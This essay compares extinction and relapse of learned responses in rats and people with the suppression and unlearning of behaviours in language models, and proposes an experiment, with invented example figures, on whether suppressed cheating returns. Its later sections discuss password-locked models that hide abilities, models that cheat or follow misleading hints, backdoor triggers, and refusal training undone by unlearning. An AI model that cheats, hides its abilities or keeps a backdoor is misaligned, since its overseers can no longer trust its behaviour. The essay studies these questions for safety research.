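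Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the surroundings change. In the most common design, an animal learns a response in one place, undergoes extinction in a second and shows the response again on returning to the first. Leaving the place of extinction can be enough, even if the animal goes somewhere new. In one experiment, rats learned to freeze at a sound and underwent extinction in the same chamber, then froze again when they heard the sound in a different one. Renewal matters for exposure therapy, in which patients face something they fear until the fear declines. According to Anselme and Güntürkün, about 19% to 62% of patients who benefit at first later relapse, often in surroundings unlike those of the therapy.

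Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the animal encounters the original outcome again. In an experiment reported in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013), rats froze for only 13% of a tone's duration by the end of ordinary extinction. The next day they received two shocks without the tone, and a day later they froze for 54% of its duration. Some of this was probably fear of the chamber, where the shocks had come without warning. Reinstatement also occurs with rewarding outcomes. Rats that had stopped working for cocaine started again after a single injection of the drug.

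In rapid reacquisition, an extinguished response returns unusually fast when the experimenter pairs the cue with the outcome again. Haubrich and colleagues gave extinguished rats one weak shock at the end of each daily test. Untreated rats were afraid again after one shock, while rats that had received a memory-enhancing drug after a brief reminder of the extinction needed three. The experiment did not include rats that had never learned the fear, so it does not show how much faster the untreated rats relearned it than rats learning it for the first time.

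### Resurgence

Resurgence is the return of an extinguished response when reward for its replacement worsens or stops. It is the closest animal parallel to unlearning behaviour A in a model and seeing behaviour B return, because the experimenter changes the consequences of one behaviour and a different one comes back.

Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, used the standard three phases with 49 rats:

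1. The rats pressed a lever for food pellets in 25 half-hour sessions. A press earned a pellet only after an unpredictable interval, which averaged 10 seconds. By the end, the rats pressed about 47 times a minute.
2. The first lever stopped producing food, and a second lever started producing it on the same schedule. Over 13 sessions, the rats switched levers.
3. The second lever stopped producing food as well. Rats that had always been able to earn food from it in the second phase went back to pressing the first, although it still produced nothing. They pressed less again over the next six sessions.

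In an experiment that Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues cite, adults who had been pressing one button more than 100 times a minute stopped pressing it while a second button earned points. When the second button stopped earning points, they went back to pressing the first, about 40 times a minute.

Animals that lose a reward try a wider variety of behaviours, and Anselme and Güntürkün discuss resurgence as part of this general increase. More pressing therefore does not by itself show that an animal has gone back to an old habit. The rats had only two levers. A third lever that had never produced food would have shown whether they preferred the one that used to work.

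#### Practice without the replacement reward

Shahan and colleagues also tested a way to reduce resurgence. In the second phase, some groups of rats alternated between half-hour sessions in which the second lever produced food and sessions in which neither lever did. When the sessions without food also lasted half an hour, the rats showed no significant resurgence later. Sessions without food that lasted 15 minutes reduced resurgence but did not eliminate it, and those that lasted 5 minutes did not reduce it significantly. Lengthening the sessions without food from 5 to 30 minutes over the phase worked about as well as keeping them at half an hour.

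All the groups pressed the first lever a similar number of times in total during the second phase. The protection therefore did not come with more of the unwanted behaviour during treatment, which would matter in a clinic.

#### How often resurgence occurs in treatment

Some children with intellectual disabilities hit other people or injure themselves because it brings them attention, a toy or a break from a task. In functional communication training, therapists stop rewarding this behaviour and teach the child to ask for the same thing, for example by handing over a card. Parents cannot grant every request, so the therapists then gradually grant fewer of them.

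*Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 25 such courses of treatment in 20 patients aged 2 to 19. Destructive behaviour resurged at least once in 19 of the 25 courses (76%), and at 47 of the 111 steps at which therapists reduced the reward (42%). At those 47 steps, its highest rate rose on average from 13% to 66% of the level before treatment, and at eight of them it reached or exceeded that level. The increase was always temporary, but trained therapists ran the sessions, and a parent who gave in would have rewarded the behaviour again.

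The 42% figure probably overstates how often the reduced reward caused resurgence. Briggs and colleagues counted a step as resurgence if the rate in any of the first three sessions after it exceeded the highest rate in the five sessions before it. If the rates fluctuated at random, with no ties, the highest of the eight would fall among the last three 37.5% of the time. The rate was probably zero in many sessions, and these ties would make false alarms rarer. The average size of the increases is better evidence, but it is also inflated because it leaves out steps without an increase.

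#### Time and lost reward together

Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested whether the effects of resurgence and spontaneous recovery are additive. They had 80 students shoot down planes by clicking an on-screen key. That key then stopped working while a second key worked. Half the students took the final test immediately, and half took it 48 hours later. In each half, the second key kept working for one group of 20 and stopped working for the other.

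Over the four test trials, the delay and the loss of reward each increased clicking on the first key. Students who experienced both clicked it 19.7 times a minute, more than any other group. The rates of the two groups that experienced only one change added up to 21.6, which was not significantly different from 19.7, so the researchers concluded that the effects add.

The result is only approximate because adding the two groups' rates counts twice any clicking that would have happened anyway. If the students who experienced neither change clicked the first key more than 1.9 times a minute, the combined effect of the two changes was greater than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers also began by comparing the groups on the first test trial, found no reliable resurgence or spontaneous recovery, and then turned to the average of all four trials. They reasonably suggested that students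 in the resurgence group needed the first trial to discover that the second key no longer worked.

Results for other combinations have varied. In one study, removing the replacement reward and returning people to the original surroundings increased the old response by more than the sum of the two separate effects. At least one other study found no extra increase from that combination.

### Why extinguished responses return

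#### A second memory tied to context

The psychologist Mark Bouton proposed that extinction leaves the original memory largely intact and adds a second, in which the cue predicts nothing. The second memory depends more than the first on the context in which the animal learned it. Context can include the room, the time since extinction, recent shocks and whether another response is earning food.

This account predicts that any change from the conditions of extinction will weaken the second memory and bring back the old response. It explains resurgence as a kind of renewal, since the animal learned that the first lever was useless while the second was producing food. Several changes at once should bring back more of the response, as they did with the students. Extinction in more varied conditions should protect against relapse, as the sessions without food did in rats.

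Haubrich and colleagues found more direct evidence of two memories. They briefly returned rats to the chamber where they had received shocks, then injected a drug that blocks the production of proteins a recalled memory seems to need to last. The next day, the drug had reduced fear in rats that had not undergone extinction but increased it in rats that had. The simplest explanation is that the drug damaged whichever memory the rats had just recalled.

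Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) point out in *The computational nature of memory modification* that it is unclear what makes up a context and when an animal starts a new one. This weakens the context account, because without rules for deciding both, almost any return of an extinguished behaviour can be attributed after the fact to a change of context.

#### Inferred hidden causes

Gershman and colleagues tried to supply the rule. In their theory, an animal assumes that hidden causes produce what it observes, and learns a separate association for each cause. Before it considers what is happening on the present trial, it weighs the possible causes as follows:

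weight of a known cause = sum, over the earlier trials attributed to it, of 1 / (time since that trial)

weight of a new cause = α

where α is a constant. The animal then adjusts these weights according to how well each cause predicts what it observes. When shocks suddenly stop, the cause behind the shocks predicts badly, so the animal infers a new and safe cause. The old association stops changing, because the animal no longer thinks that its cause is active.

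Spontaneous recovery follows from the first formula. If an animal has one trial with a shock on day 0 and one without on day 1, then on day 2 the dangerous cause has a weight of 1/2 and the safe cause a weight of 1, so the safe one is twice as likely. On day 31, the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, so the two are almost equally likely. The theory also predicts that if extinction is gradual enough, the animal will not infer a second cause and will change the original association instead.

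#### Behavioural momentum

Behavioural momentum theory compares behaviour to a moving object, with a response's rate as its velocity and its resistance to disruption as its mass. All reward an animal receives in a situation adds to this mass, whichever response earned it. Rewarding a replacement response therefore suppresses the old one temporarily but also makes it more persistent.

The theory predicts less resurgence if the original behaviour earned reward less often, if the replacement earns reward less often, or if treatment lasts longer. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compiles tests of these predictions in children with severe destructive behaviour. Each child received a changed procedure in one distinctively coloured setting and a control procedure in another. The table leaves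 out three children who showed little or no resurgence in either setting.

| Change to the procedure | Children with less resurgence, relative to their rate before treatment | Children with less resurgence, in responses per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Less frequent reward for destructive behaviour before treatment | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Less frequent reward for communication | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Longer treatment | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
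| All three changes | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The first prediction looks well supported only when each child's resurgence is divided by that child's rate before treatment. By that measure, one boy, Owen, had less resurgence than in the control setting, but his absolute rate of destructive behaviour was higher, at 11 responses a minute compared with 9.8. The second prediction failed in two of the three children, but three children are too few to settle much. Other studies also count against the third prediction, because longer treatment reduced resurgence only slightly in rats and had no consistent effect in a follow-up clinical study that covered a much wider range of durations. Mitteer and colleagues call the theory an imperfect framework and recommend viewing resurgence as choice.

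#### Resurgence as choice

On this theory, an animal divides its effort between responses according to how well each has paid. The value of a response is an average of its past rewards in which recent sessions count for more:

value = sum of (weight of session × reward rate in that session)

The weight of a session is proportional to 1/tᶜ, where t is how long ago the session was and c is at least 1. The rate of response 1 is then

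rate of response 1 = k × V₁ / (V₁ + d₁V₂ + d₀/A)

V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two responses, k converts values into presses per minute, and A grows with the total value, making the animal more active. d₁ represents the animal having learned from the presence of the replacement reward that response 1 is not worth trying, and d₀ represents it having learned from the absence of that reward that nothing is worth trying.

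With the rats' schedule of 25 and 13 sessions, c set to 1 and both levers rewarded equally, response 1 has 25% of the total value at the end of the second phase. One session without food lowers V₂ by 30% but V₁ by only 5%, because response 2 was rewarded more recently. Response 1's share therefore rises to 31%. The shift in behaviour is larger still because the signal behind d₁ also disappears. As unrewarded sessions accumulate, A shrinks and both responses fade, so resurgence should be temporary.

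Sessions without food in the second phase should strengthen d₀ and reduce resurgence. When Shahan and colleagues fitted the theory to data from their rats, the ceiling on the two d terms was 10.3 for the group with equal sessions and 2.7 for the group that always had food available. The theory accounted for 94% of the variation in response rates. But they adjusted five constants to get this fit, and the theory's signalling terms came from the context account. The success of the alternating sessions is therefore not evidence for one account over the other.

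### Can extinction weaken the original memory?

If abrupt extinction creates a second memory because it is so surprising, a gentler transition might change the original memory instead. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* tested this with three groups of rats. After three pairings of a tone with a shock, every rat heard the tone 24 more times. The standard group received no more shocks. The gradual group received five, at longer and longer intervals. A third group also received five, but at intervals that mostly shortened. The last nine tones came without shocks for all the rats. The table shows, for two separate experiments, the percentage of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing.

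| Type of extinction | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Shocks increasingly frequent | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

Only the timing of the shocks differed between the second and third groups, so the extra shocks cannot explain the benefit. But the title is a little too strong, because fear still rose slightly after the reminder shocks, and a day after extinction the gradual group was more afraid than the standard group.

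The result also supports the theory of hidden causes less than it might seem to. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, report that the original model could not reproduce the difference between the two groups that received shocks. They reproduced it by adding several assumptions, including that animals settle on a single interpretation of events between sessions. Even then, the model did not predict the overall rise in fear in the third group.

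Kennedy, Lee and colleagues, in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, gradually made shocks weaker rather than less frequent. They conditioned rats with a shock of 0.8 milliamperes, reduced it to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days, then presented the tone alone. Across six experiments, the 46 rats given this gradual extinction showed less spontaneous recovery than the 47 given standard extinction. Results were less consistent within individual experiments, which had about eight rats per group. Some showed a significant benefit after a delay but not after a reminder shock, and others showed the reverse. Giving the weaker shocks in a scrambled order or going straight to the weakest did not help.

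The benefit reversed when extinction took place in a different chamber from the original training or started three weeks later. In those cases, gradual extinction led to more recovery than standard extinction. This result is compatible with a hidden-cause theory if a new place or a long gap is enough on its own to make the animal infer a new cause, but the specific model that Kennedy and colleagues tested did not predict it.

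Other laboratories have found conflicting results. In rabbits, gradually weakening the unpleasant outcome did not prevent spontaneous recovery. The 2013 paper suggested that weaker shocks might still feel like an abrupt change, whereas rarer ones would not. Later success with weaker shocks in rats makes that explanation less convincing. In another study, going straight from a strong shock to a very weak one did reduce relapse in rats. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the drop, which was from 0.5 to 0.1 milliamperes in that study and from 0.8 to 0.1 in theirs. Nobody has yet compared the two drops in a single experiment.

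Some experiments in rats and people have reduced later fear by presenting the cue once, between 10 minutes and an hour before extinction. Gershman and colleagues suggest that this reminder leads the animal to attribute the extinction trials to the same cause as the original fear training, which weakens the original association.

A smaller return of fear can come from a stronger extinction memory as well as from a weaker original memory. Haubrich and colleagues took rats whose fear had been extinguished and put them back in the chamber for three minutes, three times over three weeks. These rats showed no spontaneous recovery after 28 days, while rats that had stayed in their home cages did. The same visits did not change fear in rats that had never undergone extinction, so the visits had probably strengthened the extinction memory without changing the original one.

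## How gradient updates differ from extinction in animals

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by gradient descent. One of the best-known theories of conditioning, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, describes changes in an animal's associations in the same way. With their rule, we can work out which kinds of return of a suppressed behaviour gradient descent can produce alone and which need an additional mechanism.

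### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, give every cue a weight, which can be positive or negative. The animal's prediction, ŷ, is the sum of the weights of all the cues present, and its fear grows with ŷ. The outcome, y, is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if none does. After each trial, the weight of every cue that was present changes by the same amount:

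new weight = old weight + λ(y − ŷ)

Here λ is the learning rate, and absent cues keep their weights. This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½(y − ŷ)², because its derivative with respect to the weight of a present cue is −(y − ŷ). Training a language model on a chosen word has much the same form. The word's raw score rises in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it, so the step shrinks as the prediction improves.

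Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an animal learns from the difference between the outcome and what all the cues present predicted together, so what it learns about a tone also depends on the other cues. Earlier rules compared the outcome with what the target cue alone predicted. *PALMS* (2026), which describes software for simulating theories of associative learning, identifies this shared error as the rule's main innovation.

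Suppose first that the tone is the only cue and λ is 0.3. After ten tones with a shock, the tone's weight is 0.97, and after ten more without a shock it is 0.03. This one number is the learner's whole memory, and it is now close to its starting value. After enough further trials without a shock, the learner would be indistinguishable from one that had never been shocked. The fear could not return with time or in a new place, and relearning it would take as long as learning it did.

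Gershman and colleagues object that the Rescorla-Wagner rule wrongly equates extinction with unlearning. Critics who make this objection usually have in mind a version of the rule that leaves out the animal's surroundings. Paskewitz and colleagues reply that the original 1972 paper counted the surroundings as a cue, and that including them changes the rule's predictions.

### Renewal without a second memory

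Suppose a rat learns to fear a tone in a red room and undergoes extinction in a blue one. All weights start at zero, and all cues have the same learning rate.

| Stage | Tone | Red room | Blue room | Response to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training in the red room | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| On entering the blue room | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After extinction in the blue room | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
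| Back in the red room | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

In the red room, the tone and the room share the weight that predicts the shock. In the blue room, the response falls from 0.50 to zero, and the tone and the room share this reduction. The blue room's weight becomes negative, which makes the room a safety signal. Learning stops once this negative weight cancels the tone's remaining weight, which is half of what it was. The safety signal is absent outside the blue room, so the response is 0.75 in the red room and would be 0.25 in a room the rat had never seen.

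A plain gradient rule therefore produces renewal without storing a separate extinction memory. If extinction had happened in the red room instead, both weights would have fallen from 0.50 to zero, and the rule would have predicted no return anywhere. Animals sometimes show weak renewal in this case. Paskewitz and colleagues reproduce it by including the intervals between trials, when the room is present without a shock and loses some of its weight. If these intervals left the tone at 0.80 and the red room at 0.20, extinction in the red room would lower them to 0.30 and −0.30, and the tone would produce a response of 0.30 elsewhere.

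The arithmetic also explains why extinction in several places works better. If the rat in the first example has further extinction in a green room and then a yellow one, each move removes the previous room's safety signal and exposes the tone's remaining weight, which the new extinction halves again. The response in an unfamiliar room falls from 0.25 to 0.06. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, rewording the forget set in many ways stopped unlearned names from returning, possibly for a similar reason.

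Adding separate weights for each cue and room does not explain every extinction result. In one experiment, rats underwent extinction with one cue in one room and a second cue in another. They were more afraid when the experimenters presented each cue in the other room, although both rooms should have been equally good safety signals. The rule can reproduce this only with extra weights for combinations, such as a particular tone in a particular room. Language models can represent such combinations, so suppression in a model could also depend on a particular pairing of question and prompt format.

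### What later training does to a safety signal

Reinstatement, the return of fear after shocks without the tone, follows from the same rule. Suppose the rat stays in the blue room after extinction and receives a shock there. Paskewitz and colleagues do not allow predictions below zero, so the error is 1. With λ at 0.3, the room's weight rises from −0.25 to 0.05, and the response to the tone rises from 0 to 0.30. A second shock raises the response to 0.59, still with no change in the tone's weight. Shocks in another room would not change the blue room's weight, and in experiments they bring back less fear.

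This is the closest the rule comes to describing fine-tuning on a task C. Training that never includes the original cue revives the response by removing something that was suppressing it. This happens only if the later training shares a feature with the suppression training and raises the same output. Mathematics problems might meet these conditions if suppression had mainly discouraged short answers, but probably not if it had discouraged following hints.

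The rule's prediction for unlearning a second target gives less support to the full claim. Suppose the rat also fears a light, with a weight of 0.50, and, after extinction with the tone, undergoes extinction with the light in the blue room. The light's weight falls to 0.375 and the room's to −0.375. The room now more than cancels the tone's 0.25, so the second extinction has strengthened the suppression of the response to the tone. This calculation assumes that both cues predict the same outcome. Virology and cheating involve different outputs, so they might have no shared outcome of this kind.

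### Why time alone changes nothing

The basic rule doesn't change weights between trials, so it cannot produce spontaneous recovery. Adding ordinary forgetting doesn't help, because the weights for the tone and the blue room still cancel if all weights shrink at the same rate.

Paskewitz and colleagues model recovery by assuming that only negative weights fade. If the blue room's weight shrinks by 0.2% at each time step, it goes from −0.25 to −0.03 after 1,000 steps, and the response to the tone rises from 0 to 0.22. An older experiment provides some independent evidence for this assumption. Animals learned that one cue signalled danger and another signalled safety. After 35 days, they feared the danger cue as much as they had after one day, but the safety cue reduced their fear less.

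A fading safety signal from the room doesn't fully explain why fear returns over time. It would affect all cues equally, but animals tested with two cues in one session respond more to the one that underwent extinction longer ago. The explanation also predicts that waiting should increase fear less in a room that never became a safety signal, which apparently nobody had tested as of 2022.

A language model doesn't forget while its weights are frozen. If a developer saves a suppressed model and loads it a year later, it assigns the same probabilities to the same text. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks positive and negative weights alike by a small amount at each step, but only during training. In the small transformers that Luo and colleagues studied, strong weight decay made the internal representations behind a suppressed behaviour disappear sooner, while a penalty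 for moving away from the pretrained weights could preserve them. Neither changed how quickly the behaviour stopped.

Palit and colleagues found that old facts can return while a model is still training on new ones, which is the nearest parallel to spontaneous recovery. The comparison is loose because in people, as they note, suppressed associations return when the interference stops, whereas recovery in their models depended on more weight updates rather than a rest.

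### Agents that replay old experience

In the worked example, each room has its own weight. But a deep network must learn to distinguish its surroundings, and it uses many of the same weights in all of them. Walther, Diekmann and colleagues tested whether renewal still occurs under these conditions in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (2021).

They simulated a small robot that moved through a T-shaped maze, guided only by camera images. Gradient descent trained a network to estimate how much reward each move would eventually bring. For 300 trials under red light, the left arm paid much more than the right. For the next 300, under white light, both paid the same. The red light then came back for a last 300 trials, still without the extra reward. During all three stages, the network also trained on random samples from a store of earlier experiences, a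 technique called experience replay. The researchers compared a store of 5,000 experiences with one of 150, and measured

renewal score = (choices of the left arm early in the test / choices late in extinction) − 1

The agents with the large store scored 0.59, so they chose the left arm 59% more often when the red light returned. Those with the small store had learned the original task equally well but stopped preferring the left arm sooner, and they scored −0.14. Rats in a similar maze scored about 1.08, and 0.45 after being given a drug that disrupts learning in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

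In *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, Kappel and Cheng (2025) found the same dependence in a more detailed maze. When agents could replay all past experience, renewal appeared even if the two kinds of lighting differed only slightly, but not if the lighting stayed the same. Agents that replayed only the last five trials showed no renewal, however different the lighting was.

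Besides keeping a memory available, replay can also lead the network to separate the red-light and white-light situations. While the network learns that the left arm gives no extra reward under white light, replay continues to train it on runs in which the left arm gave a large reward under red light. The network can fit both only by treating the two situations differently. In the agents with the large store, the higher layers began to separate them during extinction. In the agents with the small store, the higher layers never did, and training under white light overwrote the old preference.

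The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built received similar training, because they learned to answer well with the password and badly without it. Someone who suppresses cheating does not normally keep rewarding it in another context, so suppressing it is more like training the agents without much replay. In language models, a short period of fine-tuning often leaves the internal basis of a behaviour intact even without replay, which is evidence against the overwriting that the results from these agents might suggest. The agents' small networks had learned only one maze, so they may have had fewer ways to change a choice without changing its internal basis.

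### Extinction within a prompt

Some language models contain the Rescorla-Wagner rule in their architecture. Linear attention passes information from earlier words to later ones by keeping a running table of associations, which it updates as it reads. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, showed that in one type, DeltaNet, the update is exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule:

S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

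Here S is the table, k is the cue, v is the outcome and β is the learning rate. The product kS is the table's current prediction.

Presenting a cue without its outcome removed 97% of the response under this rule, but none under a simpler rule that only adds associations and never corrects errors. Qiao also proved that the response cannot recover in a single table if the items that follow do not overlap with the cue. Because real models have several layers, Qiao also trained and tested 60 small multi-layer models. In the setting with the largest increase, the response rose by an average of 0.29% of its original strength.

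At first, a two-layer DeltaNet seemed to recover 8.11% of the response. Most of that disappeared when Qiao kept the test within the prompt lengths used in training and subtracted the response to a cue the model had never seen, which served the same purpose as a reference model.

The weights stayed fixed throughout these tests. Learning took place within a single prompt, where other items stood in for the passage of time. The result therefore does not show what happens when fine-tuning changes the weights. It also does not cover softmax attention, the standard form, which has no exact equivalent in conditioning theory.

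### Where fine-tuning and extinction part ways

In extinction, an expected outcome fails to arrive, and the animal learns from the difference between what it predicted and what happened. This learning stops when the animal no longer expects the outcome. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer chooses both the prompts and the answers, so teaching a model honest solutions is closer to training a replacement behaviour than to withholding a reward. Unlearning by gradient ascent also differs from extinction because it has no natural stopping point.

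Reinforcement learning looks more like extinction, since the model produces its own answers and the bad ones get a low score. But a rat whose lever stops producing food learns from every unrewarded press, whereas a model trained with the group-based method that He and colleagues used learns nothing from a question if all its sampled answers cheat.

Context also includes less for a model than for an animal. An animal's context can include even the passage of time, but the only context for a model with fixed weights is its input. A new prompt format can therefore bring back a suppressed behaviour without any fine-tuning, as happened when Gupta and colleagues moved the misleading hints to the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning might have a similar effect on an unchanged prompt by altering the activations that the suppression depends on, but the animal experiments have no direct parallel to this.

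Theories of hidden causes add another difference. In the version by Song and colleagues, the update for each cause is again the Rescorla-Wagner rule:

change in strength = η × (what happened − current strength)

During extinction, an animal applies new learning only to the cause that it believes is active, which can leave the old association untouched. Gradient descent changes any trainable weight that affects the loss, without selecting a cause. A developer can imitate the separation by using LoRA to train the suppression in added weights. Removing those weights would restore the old behaviour completely, so this arrangement resembles a second memory more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

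Shared weights matter most for the full claim. They let learning about one cue change a network's response to another that is absent, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule only updates the associative strength of cues that are present. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2025) simulated a brain-like network that used the same neurons for many associations. The training it needed grew with the number of associations to the power of 1.70, so twice as many associations took about 3.2 times as many trials. Vafidis and Rangel suggest that learning one association partly undid others. Such interference could let mathematics training affect cheating, but it is not specific to extinguished responses. It is also not certain to bring an old behaviour back, since hint-following rose about as much in the original models as in the suppressed ones when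 Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned both.

An animal keeps learning while the experimenter tests it. Resurgence in rats fades as presses go unrewarded, and the simulated agents had again stopped preferring the left arm by the end of the test. If fine-tuning has brought back cheating in a deployed model with fixed weights, the model will keep cheating at the same rate on similar questions until somebody trains it again. The cheating also cannot get worse through practice, unlike a child's outbursts when a parent gives in to a renewed one. If the model is still undergoing reinforcement learning, its cheating can fade or get worse, since a faulty grader could reward it.

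### Which forms of return have a counterpart

| Return in animals | Closest event in a language model | Strength of the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Recovery during continued training | Weak, and none while the weights are frozen |
| Renewal | Return when the prompt differs from those used in suppression | Strong, but needs no fine-tuning |
| Reinstatement | Return after training raises the suppressed output without the original prompts | Partial |
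| Rapid reacquisition | Fast relearning from some of the original examples | Strong, if a reference model learns more slowly |
| Resurgence | Return after the developer unlearns a replacement response | Partial, and only if A had replaced B |

Rapid reacquisition does not require a second memory. In the network that Vafidis and Rangel simulated, extinction was close to unlearning and there was no spontaneous recovery, yet the network relearned the old outcome faster than it learned a new one. Its overall expectation of the outcome had almost disappeared, but individual neurons still responded slightly, and these remaining responses sped up relearning.

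Language models can show much larger savings. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they started from early in the new training, and to 96% when they started from the end. However, Luo and colleagues found that their bilingual model recovered the missing language immediately only if they reintroduced it early. After about 100 steps, its internal representations of that language had begun to decay, and it recovered much less readily.

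Models do not always relearn suppressed behaviours quickly. The insecure-code models that He and colleagues had suppressed became misaligned more slowly on retraining than the untouched model did. In an animal, this would be slow reacquisition.

Resurgence looks most like the full claim because a change to one behaviour brings back another. In the rats, pressing the second lever had replaced pressing the first, so unlearning A is comparable only if A had replaced B. Refusal meets this condition because safety training teaches models to refuse where they would otherwise have complied. When Mushtaq and colleagues made models unlearn refusal, compliance returned. Knowledge of virology does not meet the condition because it never replaced cheating, so unlearning it does not remove an alternative to cheating.

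Even with refusals, the parallel is imperfect. The experimenter stops rewarding the second lever and lets the rat keep responding, whereas the developer trains the model directly to refuse less. In both cases, the old behaviour also returns at once, before there is any task C. A closer imitation would use reinforcement learning to reward honest answers in place of cheating, then stop rewarding them. With the group-based method, stopping the reward might do nothing, because equal scores produce no update. A model also doesn't normally receive its reward as part of its input, so losing the reward would not change its context the way it changes the rat's.

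### A rodent trainer's advice

*Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an online forum post by a neuroscientist with 20 years of experience training rats and mice, applies extinction to language models differently, with the concern that good behaviour will be extinguished. A puppy that has learned not to jump up at people starts jumping again when nobody enforces this at home. Similarly, a model's alignment training might wear off if nobody kept reinforcing it.

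The first version of the post assumed that deployed models keep updating their weights in response to each user's feedback. After someone pointed out in a reply that they probably don't, the neuroscientist revised the post and moved the ideas that depended on such updates to the end of the list. If a model's weights are fixed, the post's analogy with a puppy no longer holds, because a lack of reinforcement cannot change them. Animals constantly update their expectations about the results of their actions, as the same writer explains in *a primer on operant conditioning*.

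In another exchange, the neuroscientist asked what to call the drift in a model's character over long use, and was told that a persona could plausibly adapt within a single conversation. That would be learning within a prompt, which disappears when the conversation ends.

The correction weakens the post's other example less. A dog that has learned not to steal food finds an unguarded Thanksgiving turkey, and that one large reward may undo years of training. A customer could similarly undo a model's unlearning by fine-tuning it on data that rewards the unwanted behaviour. But this is new training in the opposite direction, so it is neither extinction nor reactivation.

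Some of the post's practical suggestions have support from elsewhere. Varying the settings in which a model learns good behaviour fits the arithmetic of extinction carried out in several rooms. Backing a model up to the point where it went wrong and letting it try again resembles PEARL, which He and colleagues used to make models practise recovering from bad starts. The post's preferred suggestion is to begin alignment training very early, on the grounds that young animals learn more reliably. This analogy is weak evidence by itself, but unlocking a hidden ability took more data in small models that learned to hide it from the start than in models that learned to hide it later.

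The neuroscientist also proposed dividing each adjustable weight into three parts: its value at deployment, a short-term change that fades quickly, and a long-term change that fades slowly. This would stop one user's influence from accumulating. It would also give language models a true counterpart of spontaneous recovery, because a behaviour that a user had suppressed through the fading parts would return as the suppression faded, without further training.

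## How to test for reactivation across behaviours

I know of no published experiment that suppresses B, unlearns A, fine-tunes on C and then measures B. The experiment by He and colleagues did not include unlearning A, and the one by Kim and colleagues did not include fine-tuning on C.

Even unlearning A alone does not always affect B in the same way. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026), subjects that a model had forgotten did not return when it unlearned a second batch. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a language model to ignore one planted trigger could also disable others. An experiment should therefore be able to detect a fall in B as well as a rise.

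### Four versions of one model

Researchers make four copies of a model that learned to cheat and then stopped. They leave the first unchanged, make the second unlearn virology, train the third on mathematics, and do both to the fourth, in that order. Hahm and colleagues used the same four combinations to study links between behaviours. The percentages below are invented examples of how often each copy cheats.

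| | No training on C | Trained on C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unlearned | 2% | 6% |
| A unlearned | 4% | 21% |

Training on C adds 4 percentage points of cheating if the model has unlearned nothing and 17 if it has unlearned A. The joint effect is the difference:

(21 − 4) − (6 − 2) = 13 percentage points

A developer deciding whether to unlearn A may care more about the right-hand column. Because A was unlearned, the customer's model cheats 21% of the time instead of 6%. A test before release would have revealed only 2 points of that 15-point increase.

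The copies should see the same mathematics examples in the same order, and researchers should measure cheating several times during training, because a recovery can be brief. Both copies that train on C should also start with a fresh optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight changes. Most optimisers keep a running average of recent gradients, so reusing the optimiser from unlearning could in effect continue some of the unlearning during the mathematics training. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, copied only this average from one training run to another. The model's outputs were unchanged at first, but the next updates altered its weights.

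### When the hidden effects merely add

A joint effect in the percentages does not prove that unlearning A changed what C does to the model. Suppose that each model has an underlying tendency to cheat, measured by the logarithm of its odds of cheating, and that each training step adds a fixed amount to it. Adding logarithms means multiplying odds. In the table, unlearning A alone multiplies the odds by 2.04 and training on C alone multiplies them by 3.13. Together they should give

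odds = 0.0204 × 2.04 × 3.13 ≈ 0.130, or a cheating rate of 11.5%

The joint effect would then be (11.5 − 4) − (6 − 2) = 3.5 points, although neither step had changed the other's hidden effect. When a model rarely cheats, most questions are far from the threshold at which it would cheat. The first step brings more of them close to that threshold, so the second step pushes more of them past it, much as in the example with two weights.

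The invented 21% is well above 11.5%, which suggests that the two effects do more than add on the log-odds scale. But whenever the untouched copy cheats least and the copy with both steps cheats most, there is some scale on which the effects add exactly. Researchers therefore need to choose their scale in advance and justify it.

A reversal would be more convincing, such as training on C making the model cheat less when it had unlearned nothing but more when it had unlearned A. No change of scale could then make the effects of unlearning A and training on C simply add together. Xu produced such a reversal in a small Qwen model. Some copies had trained on number sequences from a teacher model biased towards owls, and others on sequences from a neutral teacher. All were then trained further without either teacher. Depending on that further training, the biased sequences changed the model's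 measured preference for owls by −0.66, +0.01 or +0.66 on a log-likelihood scale. Xu had designed the further training to produce such contrasts. Under ordinary training with randomly chosen data, 13 of 42 effects were negative and 29 positive. This experiment involved no unlearning, but it shows that the same difference in earlier training can have opposite effects depending on what a model learns next.

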